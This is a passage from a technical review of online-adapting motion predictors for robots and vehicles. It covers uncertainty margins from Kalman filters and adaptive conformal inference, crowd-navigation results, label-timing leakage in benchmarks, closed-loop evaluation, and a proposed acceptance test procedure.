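Kalman-type updates already calculate an uncertainty. In the EKF, the variance of a one-step forecast is HPHᵀ + σ_r, where HPHᵀ comes from uncertainty in the weights and σ_r is the measurement noise. Ivanovic and colleagues use the same sum. In the earlier example of their method, the weights contributed 4 cm², and the noise contributed 4 cm² on an open road or 36 cm² at a junction. If errors are normally distributed, the 95% margins are 1.96√8 ≈ 5.5 cm on the open road and 1.96√40 ≈ 12.4 cm at the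 junction. More data reduce only the weights' contribution, so the junction margin stays wide.

The covariance does not respond to a change in behaviour, because its formula does not contain the prediction error. When the worker's reach shifts by 80 mm, with λ = 0.9 and tracking noise of 10 mm, the 95% margin stays at about 21 mm. The error shrinks by 10% per update, so it exceeds the margin for 13 forecasts in a row, or 1.3 seconds at ten readings per second.

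The margin can also widen when the way the worker moves has not changed. In the covariance wind-up example, a minute's rest raised P 416-fold, so the first forecast of a 10 mm movement after the rest would have a margin 2.3 times its usual width. The wider margin is reasonable because the filter has received no information about how the worker moves for a minute.

Ivanovic and colleagues measured calibration by comparing the probability a model gives to a region with the share of true positions inside it. They took a model trained on the Zara1 pavement and updated it with recorded data from the Hotel scene. Their method was well calibrated before any updates and stayed so. Fine-tuning by gradient descent started well but overfitted, and its calibration got worse. A standard Trajectron++ trained on the Hotel scene was overconfident about pedestrians, so even training on data from the target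 scene does not guarantee good margins.

In the transfer from nuScenes to Lyft, calibration improved as their method received more data, while fine-tuning alone changed calibration unpredictably. Both tests used data collected in advance, so they do not show whether the margins stay calibrated while the filter follows one person.

### A margin from the error bound

Abuduweili and Liu turn their error bound into a margin. With a stored sample at distance d from the current input and a steps old, the margin is

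U = c(K̃d + δ̃a + fitting error + change in the network's own forecast).

They set the factor c to 0.9, for "90% confidence", and the guesses K̃ and δ̃ to 1 and 0.0001. When the true error e becomes known, they can correct K̃:

K̃ ← K̃ + s(e − U)/d, with s between 0 and 1.

The margin grows after an error larger than U and shrinks after a smaller one. It also grows before any error occurs if the current input is unlike everything in memory.

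With this correction, the margin no longer covers errors at the stated confidence. An error 10 mm above the margin raises K̃ by as much as an error 10 mm below it lowers K̃, so the margin settles near the average error. If errors are symmetric around their average, about half of them will exceed the margin, whatever the value of c.

Dividing by d can also make K̃ too large when d is small. Suppose the memory holds an almost identical input, 0.5 mm away, when the 80 mm shift occurs. With a fitting error of 3 mm and s = 0.1, K̃ jumps from 1 to about 16. For the next input that is 10 mm from its nearest stored sample, the margin is then almost 160 mm, twice the actual error. An engineer would need to limit both K̃ and the size of each correction.

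Abuduweili and Liu check the margin by plotting one coordinate, predicted ten steps ahead, over one stretch of the Assembly recordings. The margin generally contains the true position in this plot, but the plot cannot establish a miss rate. They did not test the margin with a planner.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction sets a margin from past errors without assuming that they follow a bell curve. To keep the chance of the next error exceeding the margin at or below 10%, it uses the 90th smallest of the last 99 errors as the margin. This guarantee holds if those errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in behaviour breaks that condition.

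Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target α with a working value αₜ that they update after each forecast:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.9γ and a hit raises it by 0.1γ, so one miss cancels nine hits. The margin is the error with rank 100(1 − αₜ), rounded up, so a lower αₜ selects a larger past error.

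Suppose a frozen predictor's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 20 mm until the worker changes tools, after which every error is 80 mm. The table uses γ = 0.01.

| Step after the change | αₜ | Rank used | Margin (mm) | Error (mm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90 | 18.0 | 80 | Miss |
| 2 | 0.091 | 91 | 18.4 | 80 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.082 | 92 | 18.8 | 80 | Miss |
| 4 | 0.073 | 93 | 19.2 | 80 | Miss |
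| 5 | 0.064 | 94 | 19.6 | 80 | Miss |
| 6 | 0.055 | 95 | 80 | 80 | Hit |
| 7 | 0.056 | 95 | 80 | 80 | Hit |
| 8 | 0.057 | 95 | 80 | 80 | Hit |
| 9 | 0.058 | 95 | 80 | 80 | Hit |
| 10 | 0.059 | 95 | 80 | 80 | Hit |

The margin barely moves for five steps because it must equal an error already in the window. It jumps once the rank reaches the new, large errors. If those errors varied, the margin would at first equal the smallest of them, and more misses would follow.

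A larger γ shortens the run of misses. The run is ten misses long with αₜ fixed at 0.1, seven with γ = 0.005 (the value Gibbs and Candès use), five with γ = 0.01 and two with γ = 0.05. But with γ = 0.05, chance misses during steady work also make the margin swing widely.

Online adaptation does not shorten the run of misses in this example, but it lowers the margin afterwards. If the predictor's error falls by 10% per step, the first five forecasts still miss, and the margin at step 6 is 52 mm instead of 80 mm. The large errors stay in the window for almost ten seconds, so five seconds after the change the margin is still 34 mm, nearly double its normal 18 mm, even though the predictor has recovered. The margin therefore has its own transient error, because it is too narrow at first and then too wide.

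Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT),

whatever the data do. In the example this is 91/T, or 9 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.25 points after an hour. Five consecutive misses are consistent with it, and so is a cluster of misses at every tool change if the margin is too wide in between. The proof works because the margin becomes infinite when αₜ falls below zero, and an infinite margin cannot miss.

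Such clusters can also go unnoticed in their experiments. On stock prices, the adaptive margin kept coverage (the share of hits) near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed margin did not. But they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, so a cluster of five extra misses would lower the average by only one percentage point.

### Using the margin in a planner

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) keep a separate αₜ and margin for each number of steps ahead. At each time step, they check the forecast made that many steps earlier against the outcome just observed. The planner must keep the safe distance plus that step's margin from other agents at every step of its plan.

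The label delay lengthens the run of misses. For a three-second forecast at ten readings per second, 30 of the affected forecasts were made before the change and use the old margin. In the example above, 34 positions in a row would fall outside their margins, instead of five. Frequent replanning limits the harm, because the robot carries out only the first step of each plan. Dixit and colleagues' guarantee covers only one-step forecasts and requires the planner to find a valid plan every time.

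They simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, 1,000 times for each setting. They compared their method with margins from an extended Kalman filter (EKF) that tracks the frisbee and assumes Gaussian errors.

| Margin | Target miss rate | Runs with a valid plan | Frisbee avoided in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | 5% | 80.9% | 100% |
| EKF covariance | 5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Adaptive conformal | 2.5% | 83.8% | 99.2% |
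| EKF covariance | 2.5% | 97.1% | 100% |

The conformal margins let the drone pass 36% to 45% closer to the frisbee on average, which Dixit and colleagues present as less conservative. But the planner failed to find a valid plan in 16% to 19% of runs, compared with about 3% for the EKF. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden jumps in the margin when γ is too large. The EKF margin had a higher share of runs with both a valid plan and a successful dodge. The frisbee's motion follows physical laws, so the test provides little evidence about people who change their habits.

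The covariance margin and the conformal margin can be combined. Gibbs and Candès found that dividing each error by the model's predicted spread gave much steadier coverage on stock data. A motion predictor could do the same by dividing each error by the standard deviation from the Kalman covariance and applying the conformal update to the ratio. The covariance would then widen the margin after a rest, before any error exceeds it, and the conformal update would compensate for badly tuned noise settings.

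### Collisions in shifted crowds

*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) uses an elliptical margin because errors in forecasting a walker tend to lie along one direction, and a circular margin has to widen in every direction to cover them. Past errors set the ellipse's shape, and an adaptive conformal update sets its size. The paper tests this margin on a simulated robot among 20 people in a 12 × 12 m area.

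In one test, 11 or 12 people crossed the robot's route at about 1.8 m/s, although speeds in the training data had stayed near 1 m/s. The table shows one-step margins with a 90% coverage target.

| Time into the run | Circle: coverage | Circle: area (m²) | Ellipse: coverage | Ellipse: area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 88% | 0.10 | 88% | 0.09 |
| 10 s | 52% | 1.07 | 74% | 0.56 |
| 20 s | 91% | 2.06 | 90% | 0.45 |

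Coverage fell sharply and then recovered, as in the worked example, but over many seconds. The last row may overstate the recovery because the average successful trip took about 17 seconds, so that row covers only the slower runs. Li and colleagues also cap the margin's size, which removes the long-run guarantee.

The robots learned to navigate by trial and error, with a penalty for entering the margins. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

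| Crowd | No margins (CrowdNav++) | Circles (GenSafeNav) | Circles, new training | Ellipses, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training crowds | 12.4% | 2.7% | not reported | 2.2% |
| Fast crossing flow | 39.4% | 26.8% | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Merging flow | 35.1% | 19.9% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| People who speed up during the run | 45.8% | 30.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

The new training sets the strength of the penalty from the worst 5% of recent runs instead of the average run. This change accounts for most of the improvement over GenSafeNav in the last two crowds, while the ellipse accounts for most of it in the crossing flow. CrowdNav++ lacks margins but differs from the other methods in additional ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of margins. Adaptive margins reduced the harm from the shift, but even the best method still collided six to eleven times as often in the shifted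 crowds as in familiar ones.

### The cost of caution

Wide margins can keep the robot from passing between people. In that simulation, the robot and the people each have a radius of 0.3 m, so to pass between two people the robot needs their centres to be at least 1.2 m plus twice the margin apart. A circle of 0.10 m² gives a margin of 0.18 m and a required distance of about 1.6 m. A circle of 2.06 m² gives a margin of 0.81 m and a required distance of 2.8 m. Twenty people spread evenly over the area would stand about 2.7 m apart, so a planner that treated the larger margin as a strict limit could hardly move the robot.

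Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) show this happening in *CoCoNav*. They ran planners ten times per setting in a simulated 10 × 10 m area. With eight people walking towards the robot, a planner that treated adaptive conformal margins as strict limits took about 102 seconds, compared with 39 for their own method. None of its runs succeeded, and most timed out. A planner that reacted only to people's current positions collided in every run.

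The strict planner failed because its margins repeatedly became infinite, which left no valid plan. Guo and colleagues instead adjust the margin itself, using the latest miss and the running total of misses above the target. They also compared three kinds of margin with eight people moving in random directions:

| Margin | Reached the goal | Time (s) | Closest distance (m) | Runs with a collision |
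|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | 20% | 58.6 | 0.60 | 10% |
| Adjusted after the latest miss only | 100% | 29.5 | 0.58 | 20% |
| Adjusted after the latest miss and the total | 100% | 28.8 | 0.56 | 20% |

The adjusted margins halved the travel time, but the collision rate rose from 10% to 20%. With so few runs, that increase could be due to chance. The method in the last row had a 10% collision rate and took 34 seconds in the paper's main comparison, which used the same kind of crowd.

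The steadier margin has a weaker guarantee than the rule of Gibbs and Candès. Its share of misses can exceed the target by up to about 1.6C/ln T, where C is a tuning constant. With C = 1, this limit is still about 15 percentage points after an hour at ten steps per second, compared with 0.25 points for their rule.

Their planner also uses the margins differently, treating them as a penalty when it searches for a plan and as strict limits when it checks that plan. If the plan fails, the planner checks fallbacks such as slowing, holding or braking. If none passes, the robot brakes and records that it had no certified action. The proof adds every such step to the allowed share of violations, so the guarantee is weakest in the situations where the margins are widest.

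Treating the margins as near-strict limits gave a closest distance of 0.65 m and a travel time of 46.8 seconds. Penalties alone gave 0.52 m and 26.8 seconds, and adding the check increased these to 0.56 m and 28.8 seconds.

### Margins prepared for a known shift

A margin can be wide enough from the first forecast if the engineer knows what kind of shift to expect. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, assume that the shift depends on something measurable, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for each value of that quantity. During use, they measure the quantity, generate errors for it, compute a conformal margin from them, and widen the margin to cover the generative model's inaccuracy. Their guarantee holds for a whole run with a chosen probability, rather than on average over time.

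They simulated a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, using ten settings with increasing distribution shift. They trained the generative model on data from half of the settings. When the vehicle planned only once, safety violations were frequent both with margins from the original data and with generated margins that lacked the extra width. The widened margins met the 90% coverage target and gave near-perfect safety in all ten settings. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions when coverage was poor.

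The method handles one shift per run, so it would not help with a worker who changes tools halfway through. Computing each plan can also take up to half a second when the method generates 500 to 1,000 errors, while the simulated vehicle moves in steps of an eighth of a second.

People may also respond to the robot's caution. A pedestrian may stop when a robot comes close, which changes the errors that the margin has to cover. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how people would react to the robot and calculates the margins from the errors in those simulations. The simulated reactions come from ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance model, so the margins are only as reliable as that model.

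## Testing whether an adapted predictor is good enough

Abuduweili and Liu define robustness by transient errors, but the averages and standard deviations they report can hide a few seconds of very bad forecasts.

Suppose a worker changes tools, and a robot then makes 600 forecasts over the next minute. A frozen predictor misses by 60 mm every time. A fast-adapting predictor misses by 60 mm for half a second and then by 10 mm, except for five consecutive forecasts that miss by 200 mm after a tracking glitch corrupts one update. A slow-adapting predictor misses by 60 mm for ten seconds and then by 12 mm.

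| Measure | Frozen | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (mm) | 60 | 12 | 20 |
| Root-mean-squared error (mm) | 60 | 21 | 27 |
| Standard deviation (mm) | 0 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| 99% quantile (mm) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Peak error (mm) | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Time until the error falls below 20 mm | Never | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Forecasts worse than the frozen predictor | – | 0.8% | 0% |

The fast predictor has lower average and squared error, and the standard deviations are almost equal. But its peak error is more than three times as high, which matters if the robot's safety margin is 100 mm. The 99% quantile does not reflect the burst either, because the burst covers only five forecasts, or 0.8% of the total.

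### What to measure after a change

Four measurements, all starting at the moment of change, describe a transient error well enough to compare predictors:

- Peak error is the largest error in a fixed period after the change, such as one minute. For a whole body, it should be the error of the worst joint.
- Recovery time should end only when the error has stayed below a set limit for a set period, such as two seconds. Otherwise one lucky forecast would count as recovery.
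- High quantiles, such as 99% and 99.9%, pool the errors from many changes. They depend less than the peak does on a single forecast.
- The share of time worse than frozen counts the forecasts on which the adapted predictor's error exceeds the frozen copy's by more than the tracking noise.

Forecasts made just before the change also miss, whichever predictor made them, so they need a separate count.

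Updates can also make forecasts worse for situations the current person isn't in. One way to detect this is to retest the predictor on those situations after every update. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) did this kind of testing with image classifiers trained on a series of tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply at the start of each new task and then partly recovered, a pattern called the stability gap.

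In one test, accuracy at the end of training averaged 32.9% across all 20 tasks, but the lowest accuracy on each earlier task averaged 0.5%. When accuracy was checked only once every 1,000 updates, that average low point appeared to be 3.6%. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports that these temporary drops in accuracy occur even when the model retrains on all the old data together with the new.

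These classifiers were learning new classes of image, which is a harsher change than a new driver, but the same check can be used for motion prediction. An engineer can save the weights after every update, run each saved version on a fixed set of familiar recordings, and record the largest rise in error within any ten updates.

### Labels that arrive too early

A test leaks future information when it lets the model learn from a label before anyone could have observed it. A recording contains the full label for every forecast, so careless test code can update the model with that label one step after the forecast instead of waiting for the full horizon to pass.

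If a car's movement in each tenth of a second differs from the forecast by a small, unpredictable random amount, the frozen predictor is already as good as possible. An adapter adds the final error of the newest labelled forecast to the next forecast.

A leaky test corrects each forecast with the previous forecast's error, which would not yet be known on the road. The errors of two successive six-second forecasts share 59 of their 60 random amounts, so the correction cancels the shared ones and cuts the squared error by 97%. On the road, the newest complete label is 60 steps old, and the error measured from it shares no random amounts with the next forecast's error. The correction therefore adds 60 unrelated amounts and doubles the squared error.

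### The October 2026 audit

Fentazi and colleagues measured how much correct label timing matters for four published adaptation methods: TAFAS, COSA, PETSA and DynaTTA. All four use gradient descent to adjust small modules around a frozen forecasting model. They changed the methods' own code so that the label for a forecast made at step s became available only at step s + d. The forecasts covered 24 steps, so d = 24 is the shortest delay after which the full label could be known. Runs with d = 48 and d = 96 simulated the further delays that real data systems cause.

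The table gives the mean squared error at d = 24 on two sets of electricity-transformer readings (ETTm1 and ETTh2) and on weather, electricity-use and traffic data.

| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.836 | 2.574 |
| Frozen model | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
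| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | not run |
| Filter bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |

Adaptation clearly worked on ETTm1, where DynaTTA cut the error by 60%. On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant improvement from any published method was 0.5%, by TAFAS on traffic, and TAFAS increased the error there when labels arrived later. PETSA was significantly worse than the frozen model on all four datasets, by 5% to 39%, and all four methods were significantly worse on electricity use. On ETTh2, repeating the last value gave a lower average error than the frozen model or any of the published methods.

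The filter bank is Fentazi and colleagues' own reference method. It takes the median of the outputs of six recursive least squares filters and the frozen forecast described earlier. Each filter's inputs are the frozen forecast, a constant, and two measures of how far recent values lie from the past day's average.

The filter bank cut the error on ETTm1 by 57%, and its updates took about 2,500 times less compute than DynaTTA's. But with d = 96 on ETTh2, its error was 27% higher than the frozen model's, because six slightly harmful filters together received more weight than the one frozen forecast. Another simple corrector, which weights its own linear forecast and the frozen one by their recent errors, avoided this increase.

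The audit also ran simple adapters with d = 1, which reproduces the leaky test. One adapter adds a running average of recent errors to each forecast. With a linear frozen model on ETTh2, it appeared to cut the error by 39%, but with correct timing it raised the error by 10%. With a neural frozen model on the same data, its error was 0.63 in the leaky test and 1.32 with correct timing, or 110% higher. (The audit's abstract describes this as inflating the gains by up to 110%, but the figure compares errors, not gains.)

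Leakage can also reverse the choice of settings. These are the errors of a single least-squares filter on ETTm1:

| Forgetting factor λ | Leaky test | Correct timing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.458 | 0.806 |
| 0.995 | 0.525 | 0.712 |
| 0.999 | 0.604 | 0.651 |
| 0.9995 | 0.621 | 0.647 |
| 0.9999 | 0.642 | 0.651 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.656 |

The value that performs best in the leaky test is the worst of the six when the timing is correct. Fast adapters benefit most from leakage because they follow the newest label most closely.

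None of these datasets contains motion data. They have daily cycles, which the filter bank uses, but a car's path over the next six seconds has no similar pattern. The sizes of the gains and losses are therefore weak evidence about motion predictors. The timing rule still applies, because any multi-step forecast has the same problem.

### Timing in the motion studies

The main motion studies avoid this kind of leakage. Abuduweili and Liu, Park and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues (in their intersection and roundabout tests) learn only from positions already observed, so their gains do not come from using labels early.

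Two milder problems are that the studies report accuracy and computing time separately, and that the accuracy figures apparently assume each update finishes before the next reading arrives. Park and colleagues' EKF ran at a third of the required speed, so in a car it would have had to skip updates, and its error would probably have been higher.

The second problem is that smoothing a recording afterwards puts some information from later readings into each position. To avoid this, the predictor can run on the tracker's live output, with the smoothed tracks used only for scoring.

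### Why replayed recordings are not enough

Suppose a pedestrian in a recorded drive stopped at the kerb because the car kept its speed. If a new predictor makes the car brake early in a replay, the pedestrian still stops. A forecast that the pedestrian would stop would count as correct, although a real pedestrian would probably have crossed in front of the slowing car.

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, call this difference the dynamics gap. They ran eight frozen predictors in SUMMIT, a driving simulator in which other road users react to the car. They tested each predictor in 50 scenarios per experiment, with either a simple planner (RVO) or a more sophisticated one (DESPOT). The driving score combined safety, speed and smoothness.

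They then compared that score with two versions of the average displacement error, one on recordings from the simulator and one on forecasts made while driving. If accuracy fully determined driving quality, the correlation would be −1. The published figures imply these correlations:

| Error measured on | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| Forecasts made while driving | −0.77 | −0.51 |

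Prediction error measured while driving was a much better guide to driving quality than error on recordings, which was useless. But with only eight predictors, a correlation must reach about 0.71 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so the DESPOT result of −0.51 is suggestive at best.

Prediction speed also affected driving scores. With DESPOT running in real time, a constant-velocity forecast, which takes 0.001 seconds, scored 0.753. A transformer that takes 0.024 seconds scored 0.616, and a nearest-neighbour method that takes 0.224 seconds scored 0.526. With thirty times as much computing time, the transformer scored 0.753, close to the constant-velocity forecast's 0.761. An encoder update that takes 0.41 seconds could therefore worsen driving through delay more than it improves driving through better accuracy, unless it runs in the background.

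In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) had planners drive using forecasts from several predictors while the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded motion. The 50 test scenes each last 15 seconds and contain close interactions. The table gives the driving score, where 1 is best, and the share of scenes with a collision.

| Forecasts from | Planner using one future: score | Collisions | Planner using several futures: score | Collisions |
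|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recording itself (perfect) | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| MTR | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR with 86% fewer weights | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| AutoBot | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |

Even with perfect forecasts, the simpler planner collided in 12% of scenes. Those collisions must come from the planner or from the replayed traffic, which never yields. The small MTR matched or beat the full one on score, but with 50 scenes, collision rates of 8% and 2% amount to four collisions and one. Distinguishing those rates reliably would take about 200 scenes per predictor.

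With the planner that considers several futures, driving quality did not decline until the average error reached about 1.3 m. T4P reduced the average error on six-second forecasts from 0.965 to 0.774 m, and both values are below that threshold. If the threshold is similar in other settings, this improvement might not affect driving at all, though a short burst of large errors still could.

Bouzidi and colleagues also measured how much forecasts jump from one to the next. AutoBot's jumped far more than MTR's, which may explain why AutoBot scored low with the simpler planner, which had to keep changing its plan. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between such jumps and driving quality. The two studies used different planners, so an engineer has to test the effect of jumps with the planner that will be in use. Jumps matter for adaptation because every update changes the weights between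 one forecast and the next, which can make the forecasts jump.

Replaying recorded traffic is better for repeatable comparisons between predictors, but reacting agents are needed to find feedback problems. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reacting agents in training but replayed ones in testing, because otherwise the score would depend partly on how well another model imitates the surrounding traffic. SUMMIT has this weakness, since its road users are only as realistic as its motion model.

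*Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) tested a driving model at two intersections. The model always reached its goal when it generated a whole path without feedback, but when it had to replan continually, small deviations accumulated and it covered 76% of the route going straight and 45% turning right. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) reports that models trained by one common closed-loop method had their lowest collision rate at the replanning interval used in training and did worse at others. A test should therefore also use the replanning interval planned for deployment.

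None of these closed-loop studies updates the predictor while the vehicle drives, so none tests the feedback loop described earlier, in which people's reactions to the vehicle become the next labels. Fang and colleagues update their model during use, but in one of their tests it did not control the recorded car. In the other, they updated it once before a simulation in which nobody reacted, then reset its weights. Their "recovery rate" is the share of lost accuracy that adaptation regains, not the speed of recovery. Zhao and colleagues used a working robot in their experiment but instructed the participant not to respond to it.

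### An acceptance procedure

The following procedure uses the worker and robot as its example. The numbers are illustrations, and each system needs its own.

1. Set the limits before testing. The planner's safety margin gives the largest tolerable error, and the time for which the robot can afford to move slowly gives the longest tolerable recovery.
2. Choose the baselines. These should include constant velocity, the frozen predictor, a small filter that corrects its output, and a predictor that adapts for the first minute and then stops. The last one shows whether continued updates are necessary. The frozen predictor must be well trained. In the audit, the training procedure alone changed one frozen model's error 25-fold, and a badly trained baseline makes any adaptation look good.
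3. Replay recordings with the real delays. Each label becomes available only after the robot could have observed and processed it, and each new set of weights only after the update has had time to finish. A second run should double the delay.
4. Inject changes at known moments, as in the table below. Re-split datasets such as ControlledShifts can supply unusual scenes, but not a sudden change in one person.
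5. Run the adapted and frozen predictors in closed loop, first with replayed people and then with simulated people who react. Supervised trials at low speed, with participants free to respond to the robot, come last.

| Injected change | How to create it | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | An hour of ordinary work | Average error no higher than the frozen predictor's |
| New tool | Add 80 mm to every reach | Error below 8 mm within 3 s |
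| Slow drift | Add 0.1 mm more at each step | Lag stays below 5 mm |
| Tracking fault | Substitute another hand for one second | Estimate shifts by no more than 20 mm |
| Rest | Hold the hand still for a minute | First forecasts afterwards no worse than frozen |
| Change of worker | Switch to another person's recording | Error below the frozen predictor's within 10 s |

The same filter has to pass both the new-tool test and the tracking-fault test, because it can easily pass one by failing the other. Of the five rules compared earlier for handling large errors, only gradual weighting meets both limits. The engineer should join recordings where the hand's position and speed match, since a jump at the join would itself raise the error.

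Statistical tests have to account for overlap between forecasts. An hour with one worker gives 36,000 forecasts at ten per second, but neighbouring ones share most of their motion and all of them come from one person. Fentazi and colleagues handled overlap with a block bootstrap. They took the difference between two methods' errors at each step, resampled these differences 500 times in blocks two daily cycles long, and called the methods significantly different if the middle 95% of the resampled averages excluded zero. For motion data, the natural block is a whole person or a whole driving scene.

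Testing peak error requires many independent tool changes. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of tool changes push the error above the peak limit, the predictor has to stay within the limit on 299 independent changes without a failure. Ten changes from each of 30 people would be weaker evidence, because one person's changes resemble each other.

An adapted predictor passes if it stays within every peak and recovery limit, beats every baseline on average error by a statistically significant margin, and causes no more close approaches than the frozen predictor in closed-loop tests. If it meets the average-error requirement but exceeds a peak limit, the engineer can lower the gain, add a safeguard or fall back to the frozen copy, and then repeat the tests. The repeated tests need new recordings, because tuning against the same injected changes would fit the update rule to them.
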